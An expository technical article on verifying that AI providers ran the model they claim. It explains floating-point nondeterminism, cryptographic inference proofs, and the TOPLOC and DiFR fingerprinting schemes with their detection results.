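# Checking AI Inference by Activation Fingerprints and Refereed Recomputation

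## What is being checked, and why honest machines disagree

Inference verification is checking that whoever runs an AI model ran the model they named, with the settings they named. Inference means using a trained model to produce an answer, as opposed to training it. Most people who use large language models send prompts to a company's servers and get text back, and fluent text looks much the same whichever model wrote it. The provider is the company, or anyone else, that runs the model and returns its output. The verifier checks the provider's work, usually by recomputing some of it.

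The gap matters most when somebody has tested a model and others rely on the result. An evaluator may spend weeks measuring how a model behaves, and the provider may afterwards serve something different under the same name. As Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) points out, the evaluator has no way to confirm that users are getting the model that went through the tests. Customers are no better placed. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *From Models to Services*, a survey of 120 security studies, observe that a customer hands over data and receives only claims about which model ran and how much text it processed. They name the missing property service integrity, and define it on a set of requests X as

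D(S(x), M\*(x)) ≤ ε for every x in X,

where M\* is the model the customer contracted for, S is whatever function actually answers, and D is a distance between the two distributions of complete replies. A further condition requires the bill to follow the published prices. Customers cannot enforce any of this alone: every cryptographic or hardware protection against the provider that the survey covers needs the provider's cooperation.

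### What a provider can change

Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, a design for proving what a commercial service ran, catalogues the common ways of saving money. A provider who holds the full model can

- substitute other weights: a smaller or older model, or one trained to imitate the original, perhaps only at busy hours;
- quantize, which means storing or computing the model's numbers with fewer bits, at some cost in fidelity;
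- skip layers, or use fewer experts in a mixture-of-experts model (a design in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network);
- cut the context, for instance by dropping the earlier turns of a conversation;
- change the hidden configuration, such as the system prompt (instructions placed ahead of the user's message) or the amount of reasoning before the answer;
- accept draft text from a small, fast model without having the large one check it;
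- replay a stored reply to an earlier, similar request.

Another possible change is to the sampler, the rule that picks each next piece of text from the model's scores, although changing it may save the provider nothing. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Anthropic's service that for weeks blocked the most likely choices, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts. It also cites tests of companies serving the model Kimi K2, in which some vendors reached only 61–72% similarity to a reference implementation on coarse statistics of tool use. Both problems can arise without bad faith, and providers have their own reasons to want a check that would have caught them.

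### From prompt to reply

A language model consists of its weights, a very large collection of numbers fixed by training, and a procedure for combining them with an input. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies them by matrices of weights, mixes information between positions in the text (a step called attention) and applies some simple non-linear functions. The numbers computed between input and output are called activations, and one pass through all the layers is called a forward pass.

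The model's last layer assigns a score, or logit, to every token in the vocabulary, and the sampler then picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the one with the highest score. Otherwise the sampler draws at random. The temperature controls how likely it is to pick lower-scoring tokens, and the seed fixes the random draw.

A model generates a reply in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass. In decode, it produces new tokens one at a time, each needing a forward pass that depends on the token before. A verifier who holds the weights doesn't have to decode a finished reply again. They can run a single prefill over the prompt and reply together, which yields the activations and logits at every position. Karvonen and colleagues put prefill throughput at three to five times that of decode, and most of the checks that need little compute rely on this difference.

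The provider has to commit to its results now so that they can be compared later. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, commonly 32 bytes, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. Publishing the hash of some data therefore commits the provider to that data, because any later change would be detectable. A Merkle tree commits the provider to many items with a single hash. The provider hashes every item, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains. To show that an item belongs under the root, the provider sends the item and one neighbouring hash per level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. For a million items, the path contains 20 hashes, or 640 bytes.

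Changing one bit of one activation produces an unrelated hash, so a verifier who sees two different hashes cannot tell a swapped model from a rounding error.

A check can fail by passing a wrong computation or by flagging an honest one, which is called a false rejection. Soundness is the guarantee that the check rejects wrong computations, and it means little without a probability and a list of assumptions. For the interactive form of *Sable*, a cryptographic proof system, Solberg (2026) states a soundness error of 2⁻¹⁰³ in a model that treats the hash as a random function. Karvonen and colleagues frame the choice between the two errors as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the provider followed the agreed specification and harmless numerical noise explains every discrepancy. The verifier recomputes, condenses the discrepancies into one statistic and flags the provider if that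 statistic exceeds a threshold. The verifier sets the threshold beforehand by calibration, which means running the agreed model on trusted machines and measuring how much their results differ. The tolerance is the largest difference the verifier accepts as honest, and accepting more kinds of machine can widen it.

### Numbers with a limited supply of digits

Honest machines differ because of the way computers store fractions. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets the scale and a mantissa that holds the significant digits, much as 3450 in scientific notation is 3.45 × 10³. FP32, the standard 32-bit format, has 8 exponent bits and 23 stored mantissa bits. The 16-bit format bf16, in which providers commonly run language models, also has 8 exponent bits but stores only 7 mantissa bits, so it covers about the same range of sizes in far coarser steps. The next number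 above 1 is about 1.00000012 in FP32 and 1.0078125 (1 + 2⁻⁷) in bf16.

Suppose a machine has to add 1 and two copies of 2⁻⁸ (0.00390625) in bf16. Working from the left, it first gets 1.00390625, which lies exactly halfway between 1 and 1.0078125. The usual rule sends a tie to the neighbour whose last mantissa bit is zero, here 1. The second 2⁻⁸ meets the same tie and vanishes as well. If the machine adds the two small numbers first, they make exactly 2⁻⁷, which is large enough to survive:

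(1 + 2⁻⁸) + 2⁻⁸ = 1

1 + (2⁻⁸ + 2⁻⁸) = 1.0078125

Two machines can disagree without either making a mistake because floating-point addition is not associative, so the result of a sum depends on how its terms are grouped. Sums with more terms can have more possible results. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, takes eight numbers whose exact sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 shuffled orders, and finds 102 different totals.

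GPUs, the chips that do most of this work, reduce the effect. In the matrix products examined in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026), NVIDIA GPUs keep the running total in FP32 and round to bf16 only when they store the result. That rounding removes most discrepancies in the last FP32 digits. But when a total is close to the boundary between two bf16 values, a discrepancy of one part in millions can change which one it rounds to. The stored activations then differ by a full bf16 step, as much as 0.8%, and the next layer takes them as input.

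### Why the order of addition changes

Each entry of a matrix product is a long sum, often of thousands of terms, and a GPU divides the work among many cores. Servers group requests from different users into batches because the hardware is most efficient when it is full. With a large batch, each core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the kernel (the program that carries out one operation on the GPU) may split each sum across several cores and add the partial totals at the end. Splitting a sum of 100 terms into five sums of 20, for example, changes how the terms are grouped, which can change the last digits of the result.

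Thinking Machines Lab demonstrates this with a single matrix multiplication. Computing the first row of the product alone, and then computing it along with 2,047 other rows, gives answers that differ by up to 1,669. This is a harsh case, because each entry adds 4,096 products as large as a million that mostly cancel. Repeating either calculation gives the same answer every time, so the difference comes only from the batch size. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't control, so the variation looks random to them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts the same explanation for SGLang, a widely used serving engine.

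When two tokens have nearly equal logits, a tiny numerical difference can change which one is chosen, and every later token then depends on different preceding text. Karvonen and colleagues report that Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, using greedy decoding, and received 80 different completions. A verifier that required identical text would have repeatedly flagged an honest server as dishonest.

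Besides batch size, the GPU model also affects the result, because the hardware fixes part of the summation order. On NVIDIA's A100, Cankaya notes, the smallest unit adds eight bf16 products to the running total at once, and one instruction chains two such units. Other GPU generations group the terms differently. The chips also approximate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots from built-in tables, with errors of up to two units in the last digit. In Cankaya's measurements, a major update of the kernel library changed the activations by 1–5%, which is much larger than a last-digit error. Tensor parallelism splits a single matrix across several GPUs, each of which computes a partial total, so the number of GPUs changes the grouping. Pipeline parallelism, which gives each GPU whole layers, does not change the result.

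Prefill and decode also give different results, because they pass the kernels matrices of different shapes. This is awkward for the verifier, which is faster than the provider because it runs prefill on text that the provider decoded. Karvonen and colleagues add that in mixture-of-experts models whose experts have limited capacity, the experts that a token reaches can depend on other users' tokens in the batch.

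Cankaya ranks the effects roughly by size, with number format and quantization first, then the attention software, then the GPU model, then the remaining factors, including prefill versus decode, batch size and tensor parallelism. This order is somewhat reassuring for a verifier trying to detect a provider who has quantized a whole model, because that leaves a larger trace than honest variation does. It is less reassuring when a provider lightly compresses a few layers. Cankaya achieved bitwise reproducibility, where two runs give exactly the same bits, by holding all these conditions fixed. Engineers can also write kernels whose results do not depend on batch size, though how far GPUs are truly nondeterministic remains in dispute. A verifier who does not know the provider's conditions has to tolerate some difference between its own results and the provider's.

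### What a full cryptographic proof costs

One family of methods requires no tolerance and no trust in anyone's recomputation. The provider commits to its weights W and attaches to each reply y a proof that y = F(W, x, r), where x is the prompt, r is a random seed that the provider did not choose and F is an exactly specified function. Solberg compares such proofs with trusted hardware, re-execution and statistical fingerprints, and finds that only the proofs rest solely on cryptographic assumptions and let anyone verify a reply at any later time without the weights. If the proof is also zero-knowledge, it reveals only that y = F(W, x, r), so the provider can keep its weights secret.

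Proving times have fallen fast. In 2024 the system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove a pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens, after a one-time commitment to the model that took 986 seconds. *TopLoc* (Ong et al., 2025) treated such times as the time needed for each token, and so estimated that a proof for a 2,000-token reply would take 23 days to generate and 18 days to validate. Later papers, including *DiFR*, repeat this estimate. According to Solberg's account of zkLLM, it is about two thousand times too high, because one proof covers the whole sequence.

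*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and 86 for Google's Gemma 3, or up to 1,855 with the work spread over several machines. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. Solberg's Sable proves a 4,096-token sequence from a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, at a rental cost of 6.4 cents. That is 50 times as long as the same work takes in Solberg's own engine, and about 90 times as long as in a conventional 8-bit one. The proof is 134.8 MiB and is not zero-knowledge. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model.

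Anthropic's FlashProve, released in November 2026, hides the weights and works on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. According to Help Net Security, its speed is about 110 tokens per second on one H100 GPU, and its 18.78 MB proof takes 17 seconds to check. An older system needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). FlashProve still uses about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary serving, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested. It accepts at most 1,024 tokens of context, which is short for a real conversation.

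Part of the overhead comes from a mismatch between neural networks and proof systems, which work with whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed prime. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) identifies a language model's many non-linear functions and its real-valued arithmetic as the chief sources of overhead, and addresses them with a separate, reusable proof for each kind of operation.

A proof needs an exact function, but rounding makes the result of floating-point inference depend on who else is using the server. Most systems therefore prove an integer version of the model, and the guarantee holds only if the provider serves that version to its users. Sable's integer model picks the same greedy token as the bf16 original at 86.3% of positions. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that, for FlashProve, none of 192 replies generated with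 ordinary floating-point arithmetic matched the integer model's top choice at every position.

Song's FlashProve-Next leaves the floating-point service unchanged and proves only randomly sampled pieces of the computation, each within a rounding tolerance. Proving still took roughly 103 times as long as inference for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, so Song falls back on proving at most 1% of replies. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this burden on the server. For models with public weights, the server does the large matrix multiplications, and the user's computer does the remaining steps and checks the products with a random test that takes far less computation than redoing them. A laptop obtained 7 to 15 verified tokens per second from Llama 4 this way. The method again depends on converting the matrix products to integers, and it does not work for closed models.

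### Two cheaper routes

A verifier who has the weights and can repeat some of the work needs no proof of this kind and can, for example, compare activation fingerprints. While serving a request, the provider saves a fingerprint, which is a short summary of the activations. The verifier later runs one prefill over the same text and checks whether its own activations agree within the tolerance. Ong and colleagues' method stores 258 bytes for every 32 new tokens, whereas the full final activations of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model would take 262 KB. Song objects that such checks need the weights and the complete text, including hidden prompts, which customers of a closed service never have. The checks suit open models, and auditors to whom a company grants access.

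The other way is to recompute only the disputed step. In refereed delegation, two or more parties run the same job and commit to their intermediate results. If their answers differ, a referee, who may have very little computing power, finds the first step where they disagree and redoes only that step. The referee can identify the correct result as long as one party is honest. In a related scheme, optimistic verification, everyone accepts a result unless somebody challenges it within a set period. Both schemes save a lot of computation, but they compare hashes, and any difference in rounding changes a hash. Two honest parties with different GPUs could therefore disagree at the first matrix product, and the referee would have to settle a dispute even though nobody had cheated.

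## TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the largest activations

TOPLOC checks a finished reply against 258-byte summaries of the activations that produced it, one for every 32 tokens. It was developed by researchers at Prime Intellect, a company that pools other people's GPUs to run and train models and uses TOPLOC to check machines it does not control. They describe it as a locality-sensitive hash, a hash that lets a verifier tell when two inputs were close.

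### Why an ordinary hash is too strict

*VeriSplit* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary hashes to check machine-learning work in smart homes. A cheap device such as a security camera offloads the work to a more powerful machine nearby, perhaps a games console, which the camera's maker has no reason to trust. The console hashes the inputs and outputs of every layer, builds a Merkle tree over the hashes and returns the root with its answer. The camera stores only the root. When idle, it picks a layer, requests that layer's values from the console, checks them against the root and repeats the layer's computation.

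This works only if two pairs of results agree to the last bit. First, the console's second run must match its first. The console saves only the input, so it has to rerun the model when the camera requests a layer, and one changed bit would produce a hash that no longer fits under the root. Second, the camera's result must equal the console's, because the formal definition of the check requires exact equality for every value it covers. A console may well reproduce its own bits when it reruns the same program on the same input. But Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the models in floating point, and the camera and console have different chips, which round floating-point numbers differently.

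The provider could instead store the activations and let the verifier compare them within a tolerance, but the activations take up too much space. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, produces 4,096 numbers per token in its last hidden layer, which it uses to compute the logits. For a 2,000-token reply, that layer alone takes about 16 MB in bf16, and the model has dozens of layers.

### Why large activations are stable

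An activation is typically the total of a long sum, and the rounding error in a sum depends on the size of its terms. If a machine adds n numbers x₁, …, xₙ in two different orders, the standard error bound says that the two totals differ by at most about

2(n − 1) · u · (|x₁| + … + |xₙ|),

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, 2⁻²⁴ in FP32. The total itself does not appear in the bound. Two activations built from terms of similar size can therefore carry similar amounts of noise, even if one comes to 100 and the other, because its terms nearly cancel, comes to 0.05.

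Suppose noise shifts two activations by 0.02, one between 64 and 128 and the other near 0.05. Between 64 and 128, neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.5 apart, so rounding usually removes the shift. The stored number changes only about 4% of the time, when the shift crosses a rounding boundary, and then by one step. Near 0.05 the steps are about 0.00024 wide, so the same shift spans about 82 of them and changes the exponent, because it carries the number above 0.0625 or below 0.03125. Comparing all the activations would therefore produce many large relative errors in small numbers, even when the machine is honest.

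The set of recorded activations is also fairly stable. After a small disturbance, activations well above the rest stay on the list, and only those near the cutoff enter or leave it. A longer list gives the verifier more evidence but includes smaller, noisier values. *TopLoc* compares error counts for several list lengths and uses 128.

### From 131,072 numbers to 258 bytes

While the provider generates a reply, it collects the last hidden layer's activations for 32 new tokens. For Llama 3.1 8B, that is 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 values. The provider numbers them from 0 to 131,071 and picks out the 128 largest, about one in a thousand.

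Listing those values with their positions would take 17 bits for each position and 16 for each value, or 528 bytes. TOPLOC halves this by leaving the positions out. Exactly one polynomial of degree 127 or less passes through any 128 points with different x-coordinates, and 128 coefficients describe it. The provider uses the positions as x-coordinates and the values as y-coordinates, finds the polynomial, and sends only the coefficients. Anyone who knows one of the positions can put it into the polynomial to get the value back.

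Fitting a polynomial of such high degree in floating point would add rounding errors, so the provider uses whole numbers modulo a prime, where arithmetic is exact. It reads the 16 bits of each bf16 value as a whole number. The sample fingerprints in the software package released with *TopLoc* all begin with 65,497, apparently the modulus. This prime is just below 2¹⁶ but larger than the whole number for any finite bf16 value, so the encoding loses no information.

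The positions run up to 131,071, so two of them can differ by exactly the modulus. They would then reduce to the same x-coordinate, where the polynomial cannot take two values. The provider therefore looks for an injective modulus, one that keeps all 128 positions distinct, and includes it in the fingerprint. If the positions were scattered at random, the modulus 65,497 would fail roughly one time in 16, and the provider would have to try another.

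Each fingerprint takes 258 bytes, with 2 for the modulus and 2 for each of the 128 coefficients. A fingerprint covers 32 tokens, so this is about 8 bytes per token. A 2,000-token reply needs 63 fingerprints, or about 16 KB.

### A miniature case

Take a model whose last layer produces eight numbers, and a fingerprint that keeps the three largest:

(0.3, 12, −0.7, 1.1, 7, 0.2, −0.4, 5).

The largest values are 12 at position 1, 7 at position 4 and 5 at position 7, counting from 0. The toy number format has three mantissa bits. A number with exponent e and mantissa m equals 2ᵉ × (1 + m/8), and its code is 8e + m. Since 12 = 2³ × (1 + 4/8), it has e = 3 and m = 4, and its code is 28. The code for 7 is 22 (e = 2, m = 6), and the code for 5 is 18 (e = 2, m = 2).

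Suppose the provider first tries the modulus 6 for the positions. Positions 1 and 7 both leave the remainder 1, so 6 will not do. With 5, the positions 1, 4 and 7 become 1, 4 and 2, which are all different. The provider then looks for a polynomial P, modulo the prime 37, with P(1) = 28, P(4) = 22 and P(2) = 18. The answer is

P(x) = 9 + 15x + 4x² (mod 37).

For instance, P(4) = 9 + 60 + 64 = 133, which leaves a remainder of 22 when divided by 37. The provider sends the four numbers 5, 9, 15 and 4.

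An honest verifier on another machine gets 6.5 instead of 7 at position 4 and agrees on the rest. Its three largest values are at positions 1, 4 and 7. It reduces these positions to 1, 4 and 2 and evaluates the polynomial there, which gives the codes 28, 22 and 18. All three exponents match its own. The mantissas differ by 0, 1 and 0 steps, so the mean difference is one third and the median is 0.

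The verifier must evaluate the provider's polynomial rather than compare its coefficients with the verifier's own, because similar activations give similar polynomial values but can give very different coefficients. The single step between 7 and 6.5 would have given the verifier the coefficients 21, 34 and 10 instead of 9, 15 and 4.

Now suppose the provider ran some other model to get this fingerprint, and the verifier, running the agreed one, finds its largest values at different positions: 14 at position 5, 9 at position 3 and 6 at position 1. The reduced positions are 0, 3 and 1, and the polynomial returns 9, 16 and 28, which stand for 2.25, 4 and 12. The verifier's exponents are 3, 3 and 2, and the recovered ones are 1, 2 and 3, so no pair matches. At a position that the provider did not use, the polynomial returns an essentially arbitrary number. In this toy format such a number has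 the right exponent fairly often by luck, but this is rarer in bf16, which has 256 possible exponents.

### The check and its thresholds

After its prefill pass, the verifier finds its own 128 largest values for each block of 32 tokens, reads the provider's values at those positions from the polynomial, and computes three statistics:

- the number of positions where the exponents differ;
- the mean difference between the mantissas, in steps;
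- the median of the same differences.

Mantissas can be compared only where the exponents match, so exponent mismatches reveal large discrepancies and mantissa differences reveal smaller ones. *TopLoc* sets thresholds of 38 mismatched exponents out of 128, a mean mantissa difference of 10 and a median difference of 8.

These limits are loose. One step of a bf16 mantissa is between 0.4% and 0.8% of the number, so a mean difference of 10 steps means that the recorded values can be off by roughly 4% to 8% on average. An example in the package documentation, run on random data, multiplies every activation by 1.01 before verification and keeps four values per fingerprint. All the exponents still agree, and the mean mantissa differences lie between 1 and 2, well below the limit of 10.

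Up to 38 exponents may differ because even honest machines sometimes produce different exponents. The neighbouring bf16 numbers 127.5 and 128 have different exponents although they are less than half a percent apart, so a tiny rounding difference can cause a mismatch in any large activation close to a power of two. A mismatch can also occur when the values on either side of the cutoff, the 128th and 129th largest, swap ranks between two machines, because the verifier then looks up a position that the provider never recorded and gets an arbitrary number.

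According to the package documentation, validation runs at up to 100 times the speed of the original inference, while Karvonen and colleagues put prefill at three to five times the speed of decoding. The difference probably comes from the baseline, since decoding one reply alone leaves most of a GPU idle, while a busy server decodes many at once. For a provider with full batches, the lower figure is safer for planning.

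### What the experiments separate

Ong's team had to establish how far apart honest runs can be and how close a dishonest run can come to an honest one. To test honest runs, they produced fingerprints on one set-up and verified them on another, varying the GPU and the attention kernel. At most 28 of the 128 exponents mismatched. To test dishonest runs, they altered the prompt, as a provider would by secretly adding instructions, and the verifier recomputed with the agreed prompt. At least 67 exponents mismatched.

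The threshold of 38 mismatches is 10 above the worst honest case and 29 below the altered prompt that was hardest to detect, so honest runs came closer to being rejected than altered prompts came to being accepted. The gap is comfortable, but even with 67 mismatches, 61 of the 128 exponents still agreed although the model had read a different prompt. Unrelated exponents would agree about once in 256 tries. The agreement is probably this high because both parties process the same reply tokens, and an altered prompt shifts the activations without replacing them. A fingerprint therefore measures degrees of difference, and a change milder than a new prompt should produce fewer than 67 mismatches.

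In the other tests, the provider ran a different model from the agreed one, or the same model in another number format (FP32 versus bf16), and the check flagged these cases too. Based on these results, *TopLoc* reports that the method detects unauthorized changes to models, prompts or precision "with 100% accuracy", with no false positives or negatives. That figure comes from experiments run by the method's developers, who tested only substitutions that clearly change the activations.

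A perfect score also doesn't rule out rare errors. If n independent honest tests produce no false rejections, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). To show that it makes fewer than one false rejection per million fingerprints, a service would need about three million tests without one, on the same mix of hardware it will encounter in use.

One limit the TOPLOC paper reports is that FP8, an 8-bit format, produces fingerprints close to those of bf16. This matters because quantization is one of the most obvious ways to save money. Cankaya ranks number format above every other source of difference, but a tolerance wide enough for any GPU and any attention kernel can still hide part of its effect.

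Small fine-tunes are also hard to detect. Fine-tuning is further training on a limited set of examples, and a small amount changes the weights only slightly, so the largest activations may barely change. This may be the more serious gap for an evaluator, because a little fine-tuning can change how a model behaves without making it cheaper to run, and a check designed to detect cost-cutting won't necessarily catch it.

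Ong's team did not test compression of the KV cache, the intermediate attention results that a server keeps for every earlier token during decode to avoid recomputing them. The cache takes up a lot of memory in long conversations, and providers can shrink it by storing it with fewer bits or dropping parts of it. The verifier's prefill uses the full values, so compression should leave some trace in the fingerprint, but these experiments don't show whether the trace would exceed the threshold.

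The thresholds cannot fix two further weaknesses. A customer might pick prompts that make honest machines disagree unusually strongly, and the fingerprint does not depend on how the provider chose the tokens.

The 258 bytes record 128 of the 131,072 activations and place no constraint on the rest. Unlike with a cryptographic hash, anyone who could choose the activations freely could easily produce many sets with the same fingerprint. The security depends instead on the difficulty of knowing a given model's largest activations on a given text without running that model or something very like it.

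### Checking strangers' machines in INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect used TOPLOC in the spring of 2025, when it trained a model with 32 billion parameters partly on volunteers' computers. The training used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts mathematics and programming problems that software can mark automatically, and a training program adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that inference, which produces the attempts, took about 4.5 times as much computation as training. The company ran the training and verification on its own trusted machines and let anyone who wanted to join run the inference.

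An outsider who earns rewards for attempts has reasons to cheat. A smaller model produces text faster, and short replies and easy problems take less computation than long and hard ones. A worker might also run an outdated or damaged copy of the weights by accident. The weights changed at every training step and came to 62 GB, which took 14 minutes on average to reach all the machines. Each worker compared an ordinary SHA-256 hash of its copy with the one the training machines had published. An exact hash works here because a copied file should match the original bit for bit.

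The workers ran the model in bf16 with vLLM, a widely used serving engine. A small addition to the engine captured the last hidden layer's activations and condensed them every 32 tokens, so no worker had to hold a whole reply's activations in memory. The CPU did this work while the GPU kept running the model, and inference slowed by about 1%.

Each worker uploaded its attempts in a file, which triggered an entry on a decentralized ledger that started validation. Validators checked random subsets of the uploads, typically within a minute, by repeating the computation as a prefill and comparing fingerprints. If a file failed, the system rejected it, took away part or all of the node's stake or reward (slashing), and expelled the node from the pool.

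Fingerprints alone would not have sufficed. A worker could have written the text with a small model and then passed it once through the large one to obtain valid fingerprints. The validators therefore also looked at the probabilities that the large model gave to the chosen tokens. In honest text these cluster near 1, and text from a smaller model adds a second cluster near 0. Further checks dealt with the cheaper tricks:

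- A reply had to run to the maximum length or end with the model's own end marker, and the marker had to have a probability above 0.1 at that point. This stopped workers from cutting replies short.
- A seed computed from the worker's address, the training step and the number of files already submitted decided which problems the worker received, so that it could not pick easy ones.
- Reported rewards and similar figures had to lie within set bounds, and the files had to have the right format.

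Numerical noise also caused trouble in this run outside the fingerprints. The trainers needed the probability of each token, but the values from the workers' vLLM output were numerically unstable, so Jaghouar and colleagues recomputed them on the trusted machines.

The run shows that the check takes little enough compute to be practical, but the reported results mostly cover speed and overhead, which help little in estimating how many cheats it would catch. The run's scale also limits how much reassurance the perfect score gives. In the longer of the two main experiments, each training step used 4,096 replies with target lengths between 2,000 and 10,000 tokens. Had the replies met their targets, each step would have produced about 770,000 fingerprints. Even at a false rejection rate of one in 100,000, judging every fingerprint separately would have flagged about eight honest ones per step,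 each of them grounds for expelling someone. Checking random subsets reduces these false rejections, but only by reducing the number of checks, including those on cheaters.

### What has changed since

The next project used DeepSeek-R1-0528, which has hundreds of billions of parameters and does not fit on one GPU. Prime Intellect therefore used pipeline parallelism to split it between machines belonging to different people. A fingerprint of the last layer can then show that something went wrong but not which machine caused it, a problem the original method did not cover.

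Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025) addressed this with a revised version, TOPLOC v2, announced in June of that year. If the final output passes, the company treats this as evidence that every machine in the group behaved honestly and rewards them all. If it fails, the validators replay the fingerprints stage by stage until they reach the first faulty stage, reject the output and cut that worker's reward. Judging the group by its final output saves a good deal of checking, but an error in the early stages goes unpunished if it shrinks below the tolerance by the last layer.

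Version 2 also checks the choice of tokens. Sampling a token at random is equivalent to adding random noise, called Gumbel noise, to each token's logit and picking the token with the highest total. If the provider generates this noise reproducibly, a verifier can regenerate it and estimate which tokens should have come out, in parallel and much faster than the original decoding. Prime Intellect describes the result as an estimate with a measurable margin of error, so the verifier needs a tolerance for tokens too. Karvonen and colleagues similarly check tokens against a reference run with the same seed.

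The run drew more than 1,250 GPUs in three days, from gaming cards to data-centre chips, and produced four million reasoning traces, according to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025). In its June announcement, the company promised a paper on the sampling method within a couple of weeks, but its blog's list of posts, which runs to June 2026, has no separate entry for one. The 2025 paper's thresholds and error counts apply to the original fingerprint, not to the new sampling check.

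## Smaller fingerprints and checks on the sampled tokens

TOPLOC's fingerprints barely distinguish FP8 from bf16, and they don't show how the provider chose the tokens. Karvonen and colleagues propose one method for each problem, both based on divergence from reference (DiFR), where the reference is the verifier's own trusted run. Activation-DiFR compresses all the activations with a random projection, which lets it detect smaller changes with less data than TOPLOC. Token-DiFR checks the tokens against the random seed that should have produced them, so it needs no activations from the provider.

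### A random projection of the activations

At each token the model produces a vector a of D activations, such as the 4,096 in the last hidden layer of Llama 3.1 8B. From a shared seed, the provider and the verifier generate the same matrix P, with k rows and D columns, where k is much smaller than D. The rows are random directions of length 1, all at right angles to one another. The provider sends the k numbers

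f = P a.

The verifier gets its own activations â from a prefill pass, computes f̂ = P â in the same way and measures the distance

d = ‖f − f̂‖₂ = √((f₁ − f̂₁)² + … + (fₖ − f̂ₖ)²).

Matrix multiplication is linear, so f − f̂ = P(a − â), and d depends only on the error e = a − â. Each row of P gives the component of e in one direction. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of e is the sum of its squared components along any D perpendicular directions. A random choice of k such directions gives, on average, k/D of that sum, so (D/k) · d² estimates the full squared distance. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma (1984) guarantees that such estimates are usually close. The chance of being off by more than a given percentage falls exponentially as k grows, and this bound doesn't depend on D, so a bigger model doesn't need a longer fingerprint.

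With few rows, the estimate is typically off by about √(2/k), which is 50% for k = 8 and 25% for k = 32. That is accurate enough, because the verifier only has to tell small errors from much larger ones and can average over many tokens.

The projection uses every activation, including the small, noisy ones that TOPLOC has to leave out. Because d sums absolute differences, a shift of 0.02 counts the same in an activation of 100 as in one of 0.05, so the small activations can't dominate d.

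### How many tokens and bytes it takes

Karvonen and colleagues tested both methods on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. Each model answered 2,000 prompts with up to 512 tokens in each of nine configurations, which makes about a million tokens per configuration at most. The reference was bf16 on an H200 GPU with vLLM, at temperature 1. Four other configurations were honest but numerically different: an A100 GPU, four GPUs sharing each matrix (with either type of GPU), and Hugging Face's inference software instead of vLLM. The remaining four each changed one thing:

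- 4-bit weights;
- a KV cache stored in FP8, the kind of compression that Ong's team had left untested;
- a temperature of 1.1;
- a wrong sampling seed.

The verifier gives every token a score, clips the most extreme scores and averages the rest over a batch. The usual measure of a detector is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random dishonest batch scores higher than a random honest one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing. Because false accusations are harmful, the study also computes the area using only thresholds that flag at most 1% of honest batches, rescaled so that 0.5 is still chance. This strict AUC is lower than the ordinary one, which the study uses for its headline figures.

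On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997 and a strict AUC of 0.985. With four tokens, the strict AUC reached 1.000. For the FP8 KV cache, Activation-DiFR needed 16 tokens to reach a strict AUC of 0.998. On Llama 3.1 8B, about four tokens were enough to detect the compressed cache with k = 8.

Activation-DiFR also had an ordinary AUC of 0.87 for detecting a wrong seed, although a wrong seed does not change the forward pass. Karvonen and colleagues attribute false signals like this to their honest baseline, which mixes several kinds of machine while each misconfigured run uses only one. The strict AUC was 0.506, close to chance, as expected for a method that checks only the forward pass.

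For the comparison with TOPLOC, Karvonen's team varied the length of the fingerprint and the number of tokens in each block of 32 that carry one, and looked for the combination that detected the FP8 cache with the fewest bytes per token. To reach an AUC of 0.999 at the 1% rate on Llama 3.1 8B, Activation-DiFR needed 0.31 bytes per token and TOPLOC 0.63. In the hardest case, with Qwen3-30B-A3B running on an A100 and the verifier on an H200, they needed 7.25 and 32 bytes. For an AUC of 0.9999, these figures rose to 30 and 54, so Activation-DiFR's relative advantage shrinks when the verifier requires near certainty. All these figures assume one byte for each number sent, so 16-bit numbers would double them for both methods.

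### Two designs that ask less of the verifier

TOPLOC and Activation-DiFR both require the verifier to run the full model. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this for the user in *SVIP*. They train a small network that turns the large model's last-layer activations for a prompt into a vector of 1,024 numbers, about 4 KB. A second small network, on the user's computer, uses this vector to predict a label that the user can compute from the prompt. The networks are trained on activations from only one model, so activations from another model should give bad predictions. The check takes each side less than 0.01 seconds per prompt.

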